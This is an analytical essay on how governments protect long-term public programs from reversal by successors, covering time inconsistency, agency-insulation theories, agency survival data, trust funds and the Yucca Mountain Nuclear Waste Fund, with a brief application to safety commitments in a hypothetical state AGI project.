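# Protecting Long-Term Public Programs from Changes of Government, and Safety Commitments in a State AGI Project

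## Why do governments try to bind their successors, and how can a program be undone?

An insulating device is a legal, budgetary or organisational arrangement that makes a public program harder for later officeholders to change. Governments use them for programs they expect to run for decades, such as pension systems, particle accelerators and nuclear site cleanups. Political scientists have studied these devices mostly in the United States, where voters can change the majority in Congress every two years and the president every four.

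Long programs are politically awkward because a government has to raise taxes or cut other spending now for a benefit that arrives after most of its members have left office. Voters value delayed benefits less, and in an experiment reported in *Why do citizens discount the future*, Jacobs and Matthews (2012) traced much of this to uncertainty about the long term. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, noted that interest groups also value a policy gain less if they expect it to be short-lived. This makes a program harder to start if it looks easy to cancel.

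Successors have their own reasons to cancel programs. Alexander Hamilton warned in the Federalist Papers that a new officeholder often sees undoing a predecessor's work as the best proof of his own ability (quoted in de Figueiredo 2001, *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*).

### A promise that is best to make and best to break

Political turnover, meaning a change in who controls the presidency, the legislature or the governing coalition, is one threat to long-term programs. But a government can also have good reason to break its own promises, even if it stays in power and its goals don't change. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem, called time inconsistency, in 1977. In one of their cases, a government offers investors a tax cut and withdraws it once they have invested.

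Suppose a company can build a plant for $100 million that will bring in $150 million. The government wants the plant and promises to take only $20 million in tax, which would leave the company a $30 million profit, so the company builds it. Once the plant is built, the company can't recover the $100 million. If the government then raises the tax to $60 million, the company is still better off running the plant and keeping $90 million than closing it, and the government gains $40 million by breaking its promise. But a company that expects the increase won't build, because it would spend $100 million to get back $90 million. The government then collects nothing, but it would have collected $20 million if it had been able to make a promise it couldn't break.

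Nobody in the example is dishonest or short-sighted at the start. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004) on the two economists' work explains that the result occurs even when officials share citizens' goals, because by the second date people have already acted on the promise. Flood relief follows the same pattern. A government announces that it will not compensate people who build on a flood plain, but once a flood comes, refusing help no longer deters anyone because the houses are already there. According to Econlib, people foresee the bailout and build on the flood plain anyway.

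Kydland and Prescott considered long-run rules that would be difficult to change. Such rules leave a government less able to respond to surprises, so later economists preferred to delegate decisions to an independent institution. Kenneth Rogoff showed in 1985 that an independent central bank could balance low inflation against the need to respond to surprises if its head disliked inflation more than the public did. New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom reformed their central banks in this way. Econlib credits the reforms with a substantial fall in inflation, though inflation also fell in much of the rich world in those years.

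### Two accounts of why politicians insulate

The two classic explanations, both from 1989, differ over whom politicians fear. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argue in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* that the politicians who agree on a law fear one another. Once the House, the Senate and the president have agreed, each has a reason to press the agency that carries out the law to shift the policy toward its own preferences. All three do better if they limit one another's ability to do so in advance.

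Legislators who wait to correct an agency until it strays may not be able to restore their original deal. The paper's example is a legislature of three members, one of whom chairs the committee and alone may propose bills. The chair and the first member pass a bill that suits them both. The agency then does something different, and its version becomes the new starting point. The chair can propose a correction, but the chair's best deal is now a different bill, made with the second member. The first member loses what she bargained for, although nobody's preferences have changed. Correction is harder still when a House, a Senate and a president can each block a law, because the agency's version stands if even one of them prefers it to the original deal.

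Politicians therefore write their bargain into the agency's structure and procedures. If they know exactly what they want, they can put it in the statute. Otherwise, they can require the agency to announce its plans, hear objections and keep a written record, which slows it down and gives groups that would be harmed time to raise the alarm. They can also assign the burden of proof. A drug company has to show that a drug is safe before selling it, but when McCubbins and colleagues wrote, the regulator had to show that a chemical was dangerous. They observe that this choice alone shifts influence between manufacturers and environmentalists.

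In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, the political scientist Terry Moe argues that politicians and the interest groups behind them fear the next election. A winning group can design an agency as it likes, but it "does not own what it creates", as Moe put it in a later work quoted by de Figueiredo. Its opponents may later hold the same legal powers and use them to wreck the agency. So the winners write detailed mandates, limit political oversight, staff the agency with professionals who will defend their own autonomy, and give the courts a larger role. Later scholars called this danger coalitional drift, to distinguish it from bureaucratic drift, in which the agency itself departs from what its creators wanted. MacDonald and McGrath point out in *A Race for the Regs* that coalitional drift is a concern even under unified government, because all unified governments come to an end.

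In Moe's account, rules that keep opponents out also keep the founders out, so a group that fears losing power will choose structures it would never choose on technical grounds. The losing side also shapes the design. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of old student notes with page references, gives his example of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace-safety regulator. Labor imposed many rules on it to force it to act, and business split up its powers as a condition of compromise.

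De Figueiredo let the fear of losing vary in a model where two groups alternate in power over an unlimited number of rounds. He found that when elections are predictable, only the side that usually loses will insulate its programs. When elections are uncertain, the two sides can sometimes reach a truce in which each leaves the other's programs alone. This contradicts the simpler reading of Moe, in which more uncertainty always means more insulation. It also suggests that people who heavily insulate a program may not expect to win again soon.

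### Can a new majority just repeal the armour?

Lewis states an objection that applies to both accounts: "If new legislation can be passed, then all attempts at insulating are useless." A hostile majority that wins an election can rewrite the law that protects the program.

The law allows a new majority to undo its predecessor's statutes. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that statutes "enacted by one Congress cannot bind a later Congress", which may repeal them, modify them or exempt its own laws from them. The case involved a limited attempt to bind later Congresses, an 1871 law under which new criminal statutes would not reduce penalties for past offences unless they expressly said so. The Court held that a later Congress could reduce those penalties by implication.

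British law starts from the same principle. Young (2023) writes in *Constitutional entrenchment and parliamentary sovereignty* that Parliament can make any law except one that binds a future Parliament, and that the limits on its power are political. The courts have made some Acts slightly harder to override. If an ordinary Act guarantees women equal pay and a later Act gives male firefighters higher pay than their female colleagues, the later Act prevails. But if the courts regard the first Act as a "constitutional statute", they will apply it until Parliament overrides it in clear words. A determined majority can always do this, but it has to do so openly.

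Contracts are a partial exception. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not void land sales that an earlier, corrupt legislature had made; the lower court, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Fletcher v. Peck*, had already found that the attempt violated the Constitution's Contracts Clause. That clause restrains the states and not Congress. Still, the case shows why a government that wants to bind its successors may give rights to outsiders, who can then go to court. (Some legal scholars, among them Vermeule and Posner (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, think the rule against binding successors has no good justification.)

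Moe answers the objection by noting that American laws are hard to pass. A bill needs the House, the Senate and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, and an opponent at any one of these veto points can stop it. Once a bill becomes law, the same obstacles make it hard to repeal. In a two-party parliamentary system, a single party normally controls both the legislature and the executive, so a new government can repeal what the old one enacted. Moe and his co-author Michael Caldwell concluded that formal structure gives programs little protection there. Lewis reports that politicians in such systems instead pay out benefits early, spread them across many constituencies and organise the beneficiaries into a lobby.

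Lewis only partly accepts the reply, since changes of party control sharply raise the rate at which American agencies are terminated. He thinks insulated agencies last longer because the president has less influence over them, so their policies stay closer to what the middle of Congress wants and Congress has less reason to terminate them. If he is right, insulation protects a program by keeping it acceptable to Congress, and will not save one that Congress has come to dislike.

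### Authorization, appropriation and spending

Veto points protect laws, but a program also needs money. An authorization creates a program and sets its purposes. It may recommend a sum but does not guarantee one, according to *The Federal Budget*, a guide from NAEYC, an association of early-childhood educators. An appropriation is a law that lets an agency commit public money for a stated purpose and period. The Congressional Research Service's *The Appropriations Process* calls the resulting payments "outlays", and they may come well after the commitment.

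Suppose Congress authorizes a telescope at up to $100 million a year for ten years and appropriates $80 million for the first year. The agency signs contracts worth $70 million and pays out $25 million before the year ends. The government must pay the other $45 million as the builders deliver, or settle with them if it cancels the contracts. Congress can still cancel the $10 million that no contract covers through a rescission, a law that takes back money already appropriated but not yet committed. The authorization provides no money for the remaining nine years unless later Congresses appropriate it.

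An appropriation may last one year, several years or indefinitely. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* notes that some other spending laws are permanent until Congress changes them. Veto points protect a program with permanent funding because its opponents must pass a law to cut the money, but if the funding expires every September, its supporters must get a law past those same veto points to renew it. Continuing resolutions, stopgap laws that carry funding forward when Congress is late, reduce this disadvantage but don't remove it.

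### Five routes of reversal

A later government can undo a program in five ways, two of which require Congress to act. Congress can repeal the law that authorizes the program. In 1938 Senator Harry Truman wanted the Interstate Commerce Commission, an independent regulator, to oversee the nation's waterways because "Transportation should be no political football," but Congress abolished the commission in 1995. Congress can also leave the law in place and stop funding the program. For fiscal 1996, it gave the Bureau of Mines money only to close itself down.

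The other three routes start with the president. The first is impoundment, which means withholding the program's money. Richard Nixon's administration released $5 billion of the $11 billion that the 1972 clean-water law had provided for its first two years. Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. According to the *Budget Glossary* (2005) from GAO, Congress's audit office, the act requires an administration that holds funds in reserve to propose either a deferral, which delays the spending, or a rescission, which cancels it.

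A president can also dismiss the program's leaders, as Franklin Roosevelt did in 1933 with William Humphrey, a Federal Trade Commissioner whose views he did not share. Or he can keep the leaders and redirect the program by order, as Donald Trump did in December 2017 when he signed a directive making the Moon the next destination for NASA's astronauts instead of an asteroid.

McCubbins and colleagues wrote that a president can change policy without the agreement of either chamber of Congress by firing agency heads and issuing executive orders. The difficulty of passing laws, which is central to Moe's reply, therefore protects a program against repeal but does much less to protect it from a hostile president. It may even help that president, since Congress needs a new law to stop him.

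### Six devices

Each of the six main devices answers some of these routes and leaves others open.

- A trust fund is a government account credited with earmarked receipts for one purpose, and legislators use it against defunding. Patashnik (2000), in *Political transaction costs, feedback effects, and policy credibility*, describes budgeting as a kind of contracting in which governments make pledges that are "not always" credible, and trust funds as one way to make them more so.
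- Multi-year appropriations, and advance appropriations that Congress enacts now for a later fiscal year, also guard against defunding, because the program does not have to win a vote every year.
- A statutory mandate orders an agency to do a particular thing, which makes redirection by presidential order harder and gives courts a reason to object if the administration withholds the money.
- An independent board guards against dismissal, and through that against redirection. Its members serve staggered terms, which expire in different years, and often have for-cause removal protection, a rule that a president may dismiss them only for stated faults such as neglect of duty.
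- A contractor-operated laboratory is a publicly funded laboratory, usually government-owned, that a company or university runs under contract. Its staff do not work for the president, so dismissing them or redirecting their work takes more effort.
- A treaty raises the price of repeal and redirection by giving other countries a claim to performance.

### What can survive, and what can die

A state AGI project, still hypothetical, would be a government-directed program to build AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. A safety commitment is a binding rule about what such a project must or must not do to limit catastrophic risk, such as a requirement to halt at a set risk threshold.

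A promise to halt has the same structure as the tax promise. While the threshold is far away, the promise requires little sacrifice and earns the trust of allies, staff and the public. Once a system reaches the threshold, the project already has that trust, and halting means giving up the system. The project can therefore be tempted to break its promise even if the government has not changed.

It also matters what a device protects, because an organisation, its direction and its safety rules can each change separately. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, but new agencies continued its weapons research and reactor regulation. In 2017 NASA kept its staff and centres but lost its destination. Safety rules can also be removed on their own. In December 2017 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, lifted a three-year pause on funding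 experiments that could make influenza and certain coronaviruses more dangerous, and moved to case-by-case review, while the agency and its virology research continued. A state AGI project could similarly keep its budget and laboratories but lose its halting rule.

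## Do programs designed to resist political control last longer?

For decades, political scientists assumed that government agencies almost never ended. The best-known evidence came from Herbert Kaufman's 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, which found that only 27 of 421 federal agencies had ended. If that rate were typical, protecting an agency from political control would hardly affect its survival, because nearly every agency would last without protection.

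Kaufman's sample favoured survivors, though. He looked at the agencies that existed in 1923 and those that existed in 1973. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, points out that this omits any agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. Kaufman also counted only agencies inside executive departments such as Agriculture or the Treasury, and these agencies may last longer than independent ones.

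Comparing 1923 with 1973 misses many organisations that were created and closed in between. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) traced 63 organisations created during Franklin Roosevelt's first term in the 1930s and found that more than half lasted no longer than 12 years. It also notes that Kaufman admitted his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity".

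### How often agencies end, and when

Lewis compiled a new list of agencies created between 1946 and 1997 from the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory. Of these 426 agencies, 251 (59%) had ended by the close of 1997. Lewis's 2002 paper gives 62%, but the 2004 article on insulated agencies, which uses nearly the same data, reports the correct percentage and a median lifetime of ten years.

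He left out advisory bodies, multilateral agencies and research institutions, including the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA. So his results don't cover contractor-operated laboratories.

An agency was counted as terminated if it disappeared along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. In most cases another agency took over the work, so a program could expand in the same year that its agency was counted as terminated. When the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, for example, four older narcotics agencies disappeared from the directory, but federal drug enforcement grew.

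Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that an agency's risk of being abolished rises after it starts work, peaks at about five years and then falls. This pattern fits neither of two earlier accounts. An older theory held that an agency is most vulnerable when it is new and becomes safer as it gains allies. Theories of insulation imply that an agency is safer at first, while its founders still hold power, and more vulnerable later, when their coalition breaks up.

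Their explanation is that politicians need time to find out whether an agency is failing or straying, since the evidence comes mostly from occasional scandals and disasters. Closing an agency is also expensive at first and hard to undo, so politicians have reason to wait. They therefore predicted that large deficits would make closures less likely, and the data supported this, although politicians usually present closures as a way to save money.

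### What a change of party does

Lewis measured the effect of political turnover with a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool for studying survival. The model estimates how much each factor multiplies the hazard, which is the chance that a surviving agency will end in a given year. It does not require an assumption about how the hazard changes with an agency's age.

An agency's risk of being terminated in a given year rose by about 67% under an unfriendly president, meaning one from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. A 4% risk, for example, would rise to nearly 7%. The risk roughly doubled under unified government, in which one party holds both Congress and the presidency. Under divided government, an agency's defenders are more likely to control one of the branches and can block its termination. The risk also more than doubled during war, as presidents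 reorganised agencies to mobilise.

An agency is most at risk when control passes completely from one party to the other. Lewis reports that this raises the hazard by 236%, which he calculated by adding the separate percentages. But effects in a Cox model multiply, and multiplying them gives an increase of about 385%. Both figures include the effect of unified government, which was also present under the founding party. Excluding that effect, an agency's risk under unified control by the other party is about 2.8 times its risk under unified control by the founding party. A new House majority alone had no clear effect.

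Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to be terminated as those created by executive action, which presidents can often close without asking Congress.

In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) studied programs, which founders usually care about more than agencies. They followed the federal domestic programs established between 1971 and 2003 and found that terminations and restructurings were common. Programs were most likely to be killed, transformed or cut when the partisan make-up of the current Congress differed a lot from that of the Congress that had enacted them. Citing their work, the political scientist Eric Patashnik said in an interview with the Niskanen Center that a program has a 4 to 5% chance of dying or changing form in each of its first ten years. At that rate, between a third and two-fifths of programs would die or change form within a decade.

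Turnover is only part of the explanation. Boin and colleagues found that 83% of the New Deal organisations that ended did so while the party that had founded them, the Democrats, held both the presidency and Congress. Ronald Reagan, who campaigned against big government, didn't abolish any. Some of the organisations that closed early were relief bodies, which were no longer needed once unemployment fell.

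### The five features

Lewis's 2004 article asks whether agencies last longer if Congress has shielded them from the president. He looked at five features:

- Congress created the agency by statute.
- Congress exempted it from reorganisation authority, a power that presidents held for most of the period from 1945 to 1984. It let them send Congress a plan to merge or abolish agencies, which took effect unless Congress objected.
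- The agency could bypass the usual review by the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that otherwise edits an agency's funding request before Congress sees it.
- Its leaders served fixed terms.
- A party-balancing rule limited how many of its leaders could come from one party.

He made these estimates with a log-normal model, which assumes that the logarithm of an agency's lifetime follows a bell curve. Each feature adds its coefficient to the centre of that curve. Because the scale is logarithmic, this multiplies the median lifetime.

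| Feature | Coefficient | Effect on median lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 0.49 | × 1.6 |
| Exempt from reorganisation authority | 2.45 | × 11.6 |
| Bypasses normal budget review | 1.41 | × 4.1 |
| Fixed terms | 0.43 | × 1.5 |
| Party-balancing rule | 1.16 | × 3.2 |
| Run by a board or commission (a control) | −0.69 | × 0.5 |

Programs with all five features tend to last longer, but those with only a board or commission tend to end sooner. Lewis notes that many official reports have criticised commissions as slow and inefficient, which may make them easier to abolish.

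An agency's chance of surviving to age t is S(t) = 1 − Φ((ln t − u)/σ), where u is the centre of the curve and σ is its spread, which Lewis estimated at 1.39. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For an agency created by executive action, with every other variable at zero, u is the model's constant, 2.26. At ten years, ln t is 2.30, so (ln t − u)/σ is (2.30 − 2.26)/1.39, or about 0.03. Slightly more than half of the bell curve lies below 0.03, so the agency has a 49% chance of surviving ten years.

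Suppose Congress instead creates a commission by statute, without fixed terms or party balance. Then u is 2.26 + 0.49 − 0.69 = 2.06, and the chance of surviving ten years falls to 43%. Adding both protections raises u to 3.65, the chance of surviving ten years to 83%, and the median lifetime from about 8 years to about 38.

An ordinary statutory agency with a single head has a 63% chance of surviving. A statutory commission with fixed terms but no party balance has only a 55% chance, so fixed terms alone don't make up for the lower survival rate of commissions. A government that sets up a board with staggered terms but no party balance might therefore have done better, by this measure, with an ordinary agency.

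Fixed terms and party-balance rules make it harder for a president to steer an agency, but no harder for Congress to abolish it. If they still lengthen the agency's life, something other than the difficulty of passing laws must help explain why. Lewis takes this as support for his view that insulated agencies survive because their policies stay acceptable to Congress. However, he had no measure of those policies, so he had to assume that link.

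### Does the insulation cause the long life?

Congress chooses which agencies to insulate, and it may choose the ones it values most, which would probably have lasted anyway. Lewis tried to account for this by controlling for divided government at the time of creation, and in other versions for the size of the majority and the year of founding. The results held, but none of these controls measures how much a particular Congress valued a particular agency.

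What an agency does also makes a large difference. Regulatory agencies have a coefficient of 0.94 in the same model, so an ordinary statutory agency with no board, fixed terms or party balance has an 84% chance of surviving ten years if it is a regulator. That is about the same as the chance for the well-protected commission in the example, which was not a regulator.

The features overlap, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Only 59 agencies in the data had fixed terms and only 23 had party-balancing rules, and all but one of those 23 were commissions. The evidence on fixed terms is the weakest. Their effect is statistically significant only by a lenient standard, and not even by that standard when Lewis corrects for counting the same agency in multiple years. The very large coefficient for exemption from reorganisation authority is also unreliable, because only one exempt agency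 ended. Presidents lost that authority in the 1980s, so the exemption no longer distinguishes one agency from another.

When Lewis added political turnover to his 2004 models, an unfriendly president raised an agency's hazard of termination by 65%, and insulated agencies still lasted longer. But the models assume that this increase is the same for insulated and ordinary agencies. They show that insulated agencies face less risk overall, not whether insulation reduces the added risk when the other party wins.

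Later studies support some of these findings better than others. Boin and colleagues found that having a board raised a New Deal organisation's risk of termination for about six and a half years and lowered it afterwards. Independence from existing departments followed a similar pattern, while creation by law made no significant difference. Their sample is small, but it has the advantage that every organisation began under the same president in the same economic crisis.

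Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016), in *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, followed 142 independent federal agencies from 1933 to 2011, by which time 52% had ended. They ranked each agency's legal origin on a four-step scale from an act of Congress down to a departmental order, and each step down raised the risk of ending by about 57%. Agencies with boards had a lower risk, but the difference could have been due to chance. Neither study measured fixed terms or party balance separately from boards, so Lewis's most striking result, that commissions with both last a long time, still rests on his own data. The evidence that agencies created by statute last longer is stronger, because it comes from two largely different sets of agencies.

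### Programs that people depend on

A program may also survive because people come to rely on it and will fight to keep it. Social Security, the federal pension system, is the usual example. In this account, legal protections matter less than who would lose if the program ended. Lewis wrote that he would ideally have measured how much support each agency had from the people it served, but no such measure existed, so he used the agency's type of work as a substitute. Some of the durability he attributes to structure may therefore be due to support he couldn't measure directly.

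In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik argues that reforms last when they destroy the network of interests around the old policy and change the politics of the issue. Airline deregulation did this. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled fares and routes, closed in 1985, and airlines reorganised their business around competition.

Federal procurement reform in the 1990s was less complete. The reformers wanted contracting officers to take more initiative and spend less time defending their decisions against losing bidders. According to *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman 2008), they won over much of the career workforce, gained new allies among technology suppliers and abolished a forum that heard bidders' protests. But the old interest groups remained, and members of Congress still gained more from exposing scandals than from defending risk-taking. Patashnik concluded that the new culture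 never took hold.

Large programs with many beneficiaries can fail too. Congress passed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act in 1988 to extend health insurance for older Americans, and repealed it 16 months later (IBM Center for The Business of Government). The law charged better-off retirees a new surtax before some of the main benefits began, so it created organised opponents faster than supporters. Patashnik and Weaver call such effects self-undermining feedback, and urge policy analysts to look for them before a law passes (*Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, 2020).

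A bill's sponsors sometimes have to give up durability to get it through Congress. Scheffler (2024) argues that this happened with the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Significant sections have since disappeared, and the whole law was nearly invalidated more than once. He concludes that new social programs are quite vulnerable, even if old ones are hard to dismantle.

This account fits how an agency's risk changes with age. Carpenter and Lewis suggest that an agency might be safe at first because its founders are still in power, become exposed as they leave, and then grow safer again as it builds its own support. Insulation could help by protecting the agency until it has that support. But the New Deal boards fit this idea poorly, since they were at higher risk in the years when protection would have been most useful.

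The two explanations are hard to distinguish without a direct measure of support, and both could be true, but they lead to different advice. If structure matters more, founders should concentrate on the statute and the appointment rules. If supporters matter more, founders should concentrate on early benefits and organised beneficiaries, as politicians in parliamentary systems do. Patashnik and Zelizer warn that this second strategy is unreliable too, because a policy's power to reshape politics is "contingent, conditional, and contested". The strategy is also harder to apply to a safety rule than to a pension, because pensioners know what they would lose, while people spared an accident may never know that a rule protected them.

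### An agency can survive and still change course

Every study of agencies described here measures whether an organisation still exists, but founders usually want more than survival. The 2016 study by Boin and colleagues also recorded changes in the mission statements that agencies supplied to the *Government Manual*. The 142 agencies made 153 major changes, or about one per agency every 20 years, and 1,029 minor ones. Forty-two agencies never changed their missions, while 13 did so at least 20 times.

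Agencies that revised their missions in the two years after Congress passed a law affecting them had a lower risk of termination. Those that did so in the year before such a law had about seven times the usual risk. Some of the agencies that revised early may already have been in trouble and trying to save themselves, so the revision may not have caused the termination. Still, the pattern suggests that agencies survive partly by following new instructions from Congress, which is a problem for founders who insulated an agency so that it would keep following the old ones.

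Fixed terms don't guarantee steady policy either. Lewis cites research showing that presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board through new appointments, even though its members serve fixed terms. None of the datasets records whether a particular rule inside an agency survived, and a safety commitment would be such a rule.

Lewis's data end in 1997 and the 2016 study's end in 2011. No published survival study appears to cover 2025 and 2026, the most severe recent test of these protections. Court rulings in 2026 on the president's power to remove board members may have changed how well a fixed term protects them.

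A count of terminated agencies could easily miss some of what happened in 2025. Brookings' *How will we know if DOGE is succeeding?* describes how the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team under Elon Musk, disabled the U.S. Agency for International Development. The team fired the staff, cut off their access to computers and took the sign off the building, without asking Congress to repeal the law behind the agency's work.

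The agency lost 92% of its staff, according to American University (2026). The Minority Business Development Agency lost 51%, even though Congress had made it permanent by statute in 2021. The Department of Homeland Security, which the president favoured, lost 1%. A statute may halve the risk that an agency formally ends, as Lewis found, but still not protect its employees' jobs.

Congress kept funding most of the agencies the president had asked it to close. According to Wake Up To Politics' *DOGE's Final Failure*, Donald Trump requested no money for AmeriCorps, the national service program, or for the parent agency of the broadcaster Voice of America. Congress gave AmeriCorps $1.25 billion and the parent agency $653 million.

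## What does a dedicated trust fund protect?

Legislators create trust funds to spare programs the yearly vote that AmeriCorps had to win. This works only if the law also gives an agency permission to spend the fund's money, and several well-known funds have lacked that permission for decades.

### From the fee to the payment

Congress starts by imposing a tax or fee and dedicating the proceeds to one purpose. Suppose the fee raises $100 million. The Treasury credits the program's account with $100 million but doesn't put the cash aside. It uses the cash to pay whatever bills the government has that week, and gives the account Treasury securities of the same value, which usually earn interest. When the program later has to pay a contractor, the Treasury redeems some of the securities, and it has to find the cash by taxing, borrowing or spending less elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service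 therefore treats these balances as future obligations of the government and not as real resources. (The Railroad Retirement fund is an exception, since it may buy shares.)

Money can't leave a trust fund without legal permission to spend it. Social Security has permanent permission, so pensions go out whether or not Congress passes a budget. According to GAO's *Federal Trust Funds and Other Dedicated Funds* (2020), nearly 98% of the money leaving trust funds and similar accounts does so without further action by Congress. Most of that money comes from the big benefit programs, though. A smaller fund can hold billions of dollars and still need an appropriation every year before its agency can spend the money.

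So a law may protect a trust fund's balance by reserving it for one purpose, without protecting spending from the fund. Congress even benefits slightly when the money goes unspent. Since 1968 the government has reported a single budget total that includes the trust funds, so each dollar of fee income that a fund collects and doesn't spend reduces that year's deficit by a dollar.

Neither kind of protection binds Congress. A private trustee has a legal duty to the beneficiary, but most federal trust funds involve no such duty. Congress ended one of these funds, the General Revenue Sharing trust fund, which had sent federal money to state and local governments. The "trust fund" label also matters little. Budget officials class two of the accounts described below, for nuclear waste and for conservation, as "special funds", but they work the same way.

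### Why politicians create them

Patashnik (2000), in *Putting Trust in the US Budget*, argued that officeholders use trust funds mainly to reduce political uncertainty and to bind governments far in the future. Social Security is the standard example. Franklin Roosevelt insisted that workers pay for it through a payroll tax, and reportedly said that with those taxes in place "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program". People who have paid the tax for forty years tend to feel that they have bought their pension, and that a politician who cuts it is taking something that belongs to them.

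In *Conclusions*, the last chapter of the book, Patashnik argues that such promises have value even though a later majority can repeal them, and that inherited commitments still leave today's politicians meaningful choices. Trust funds let a program's supporters appeal to moral rights, and they influence what later disputes are about. Social Security's reserves, for example, are officially projected to run out in the early 2030s, after which the law will allow the program to pay only what its taxes bring in. Congress argues far more about how to close that gap than about whether to have the program.

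Patashnik found that trust funds have a poor record of setting aside real resources in advance, and concluded that they work best when they rely on what officeholders already want to do. The Congressional Research Service quotes a similar but blunter claim, that "a trust fund is only as secure as its beneficiaries are powerful."

Politicians know that dedicating revenue limits them, and sometimes they refuse to do it. Jimmy Carter asked Congress to tax oil companies' windfall profits and put the proceeds into an Energy Security Trust Fund, which would pay for things such as energy research and public transport. In 1980 Congress passed the tax but rejected the fund. *Barriers to trust fund adoption*, another chapter of Patashnik's book, examines this case because Congress normally rejects the tax too when a proposed trust fund fails. A Harris survey found 85% in favour and only 10% against,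 so voters weren't the obstacle. Much of the debate in Congress was about whether a trust fund was a proper way to pay for energy policy at all. Even if Congress had created the fund, it would have lost its income within a few years, because the tax raised almost nothing after oil prices collapsed in 1986. Congress repealed the tax in 1988.

### Yucca Mountain

The Nuclear Waste Fund has plenty of income but almost no authority to spend it. Congress created it in the Nuclear Waste Policy Act, which it passed in December 1982 and Ronald Reagan signed the following month. Under the act, power companies would pay a fee of 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity, or roughly $8 million a year for a large reactor (World Nuclear News, *Court orders halt to nuclear waste fees*, 2013). In return, the Department of Energy would start taking away their spent fuel, which stays dangerous for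 many thousands of years, by January 31, 1998. The companies had little choice but to agree, because no reactor could get a licence without a disposal contract.

According to *Civilian Nuclear Waste Disposal* (Holt 2021), Congress told the department in 1987 to study only one site for an underground repository, Yucca Mountain in the Nevada desert. That spared the other two candidate sites, in Texas and Washington State. Congressmen from those two states then held the top two posts in the House. President George W. Bush recommended Yucca Mountain in February 2002, Nevada's governor vetoed it in April, as the act allowed, and Congress overrode the veto in July. In June 2008 the department applied for a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the independent agency that oversees reactors. It hoped to open the repository 22 years late, in 2020.

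By then Harry Reid of Nevada led the Senate majority, and Barack Obama had campaigned against the project. In March 2010 his administration asked the commission for permission to withdraw the application permanently. The commission's licensing board refused because the act required a decision on it. But the administration also stopped asking Congress for money for the repository, and Congress gave the department none in fiscal 2011. The department closed its waste office and the commission halted its review, citing its budget, even though the act was still in force and no money had been taken from the fund.

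South Carolina and Washington State, which wanted to send the waste they were storing to a repository, joined several other parties in suing the commission. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for them by two votes to one (*In re Aiken County*, 2013). The commission still had at least $11.1 million that Congress had appropriated for the review. Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote that it had to keep working while that money lasted, even though there was not enough to finish the job. An agency may not justify stopping by "political guesswork about future congressional appropriations", and it may not treat a small budget as an order to stop, because Congress gives orders by passing laws. Even a president who wants to spend less than Congress has provided must ask Congress to rescind the money.

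The commission's staff used the money to finish their safety report by January 2015, which was more than Chief Judge Merrick Garland had expected. In his dissent, he thought the sum was so small that the commission would do little more than unpack its boxes and pack them up again. The report found that the sealed repository would meet the standards for a million years. The staff advised against authorising construction until the government had settled the land and water rights and completed an environmental study. The commission's chairman estimated that finishing the licence review would cost another $330 million, which Congress has never provided. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Waste Fund Expenditures* (2025) records that the commission spent $292 in May 2025, had spent $13.3 million since the ruling, and had $209,094 left.

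The ruling protected only money that Congress had already appropriated, not the billions still in the fund. Kavanaugh accepted that the executive cannot go ahead with a program if Congress appropriates nothing for it.

Three months later the same court ruled on the fee. The act required the energy secretary to judge each year whether the fee was too high or too low. With no repository in prospect, the department calculated that the fund might end up anywhere between a $2 trillion deficit and a $4.9 trillion surplus, and said it couldn't decide. In *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. United States Department of Energy* (2013), the judges called that range useless. They ordered the secretary to propose a fee of zero until he complied with the act or Congress adopted another plan. Collection stopped in May 2014, when the fee was raising about $750 million a year, according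 to Earth Track's *Nuclear Waste Fund*. The administration had only halted the work, but this led to the loss of the fund's fee income too, because an earmark ties the payment to the program and gives the people who pay it an argument for stopping once the program stops.

The fund has kept growing on interest. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary* gives these main items up to September 30, 2025:

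| | Since 1983 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fees received from power companies | $21.8 billion | $8 million |
| Interest, gains and other revenue | $37.3 billion | $1.95 billion |
| Spending on waste disposal | $11.5 billion | $22 million |
| Part of that spending on the first repository | $7.5 billion | $2 million |
| Balance | $51.4 billion | up $1.93 billion |

The fund now earns nearly 90 times what the program spends. Congress appropriated $12.04 million from it for each of fiscal years 2025 and 2026, and the Department of Energy requests the same amount for 2027 in its *Nuclear Waste Disposal FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. At that rate, the balance would last more than 4,000 years even if it earned no more interest.

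Congress has had little reason to appropriate more. Spending from the fund has to fit under the same yearly ceiling as other energy and water projects, so money for Yucca Mountain leaves less for projects that members' constituents want. Donald Trump's first administration asked for money to restart the licence review in three successive budgets, and Congress refused each time. The 1982 act also removed one common means of impoundment, though this has made little difference because Congress appropriates so little. Most agencies must wait for the Office of Management and Budget to release their appropriations in portions, but the office's *Nuclear Waste Disposal* notes that money appropriated from this fund is exempt.

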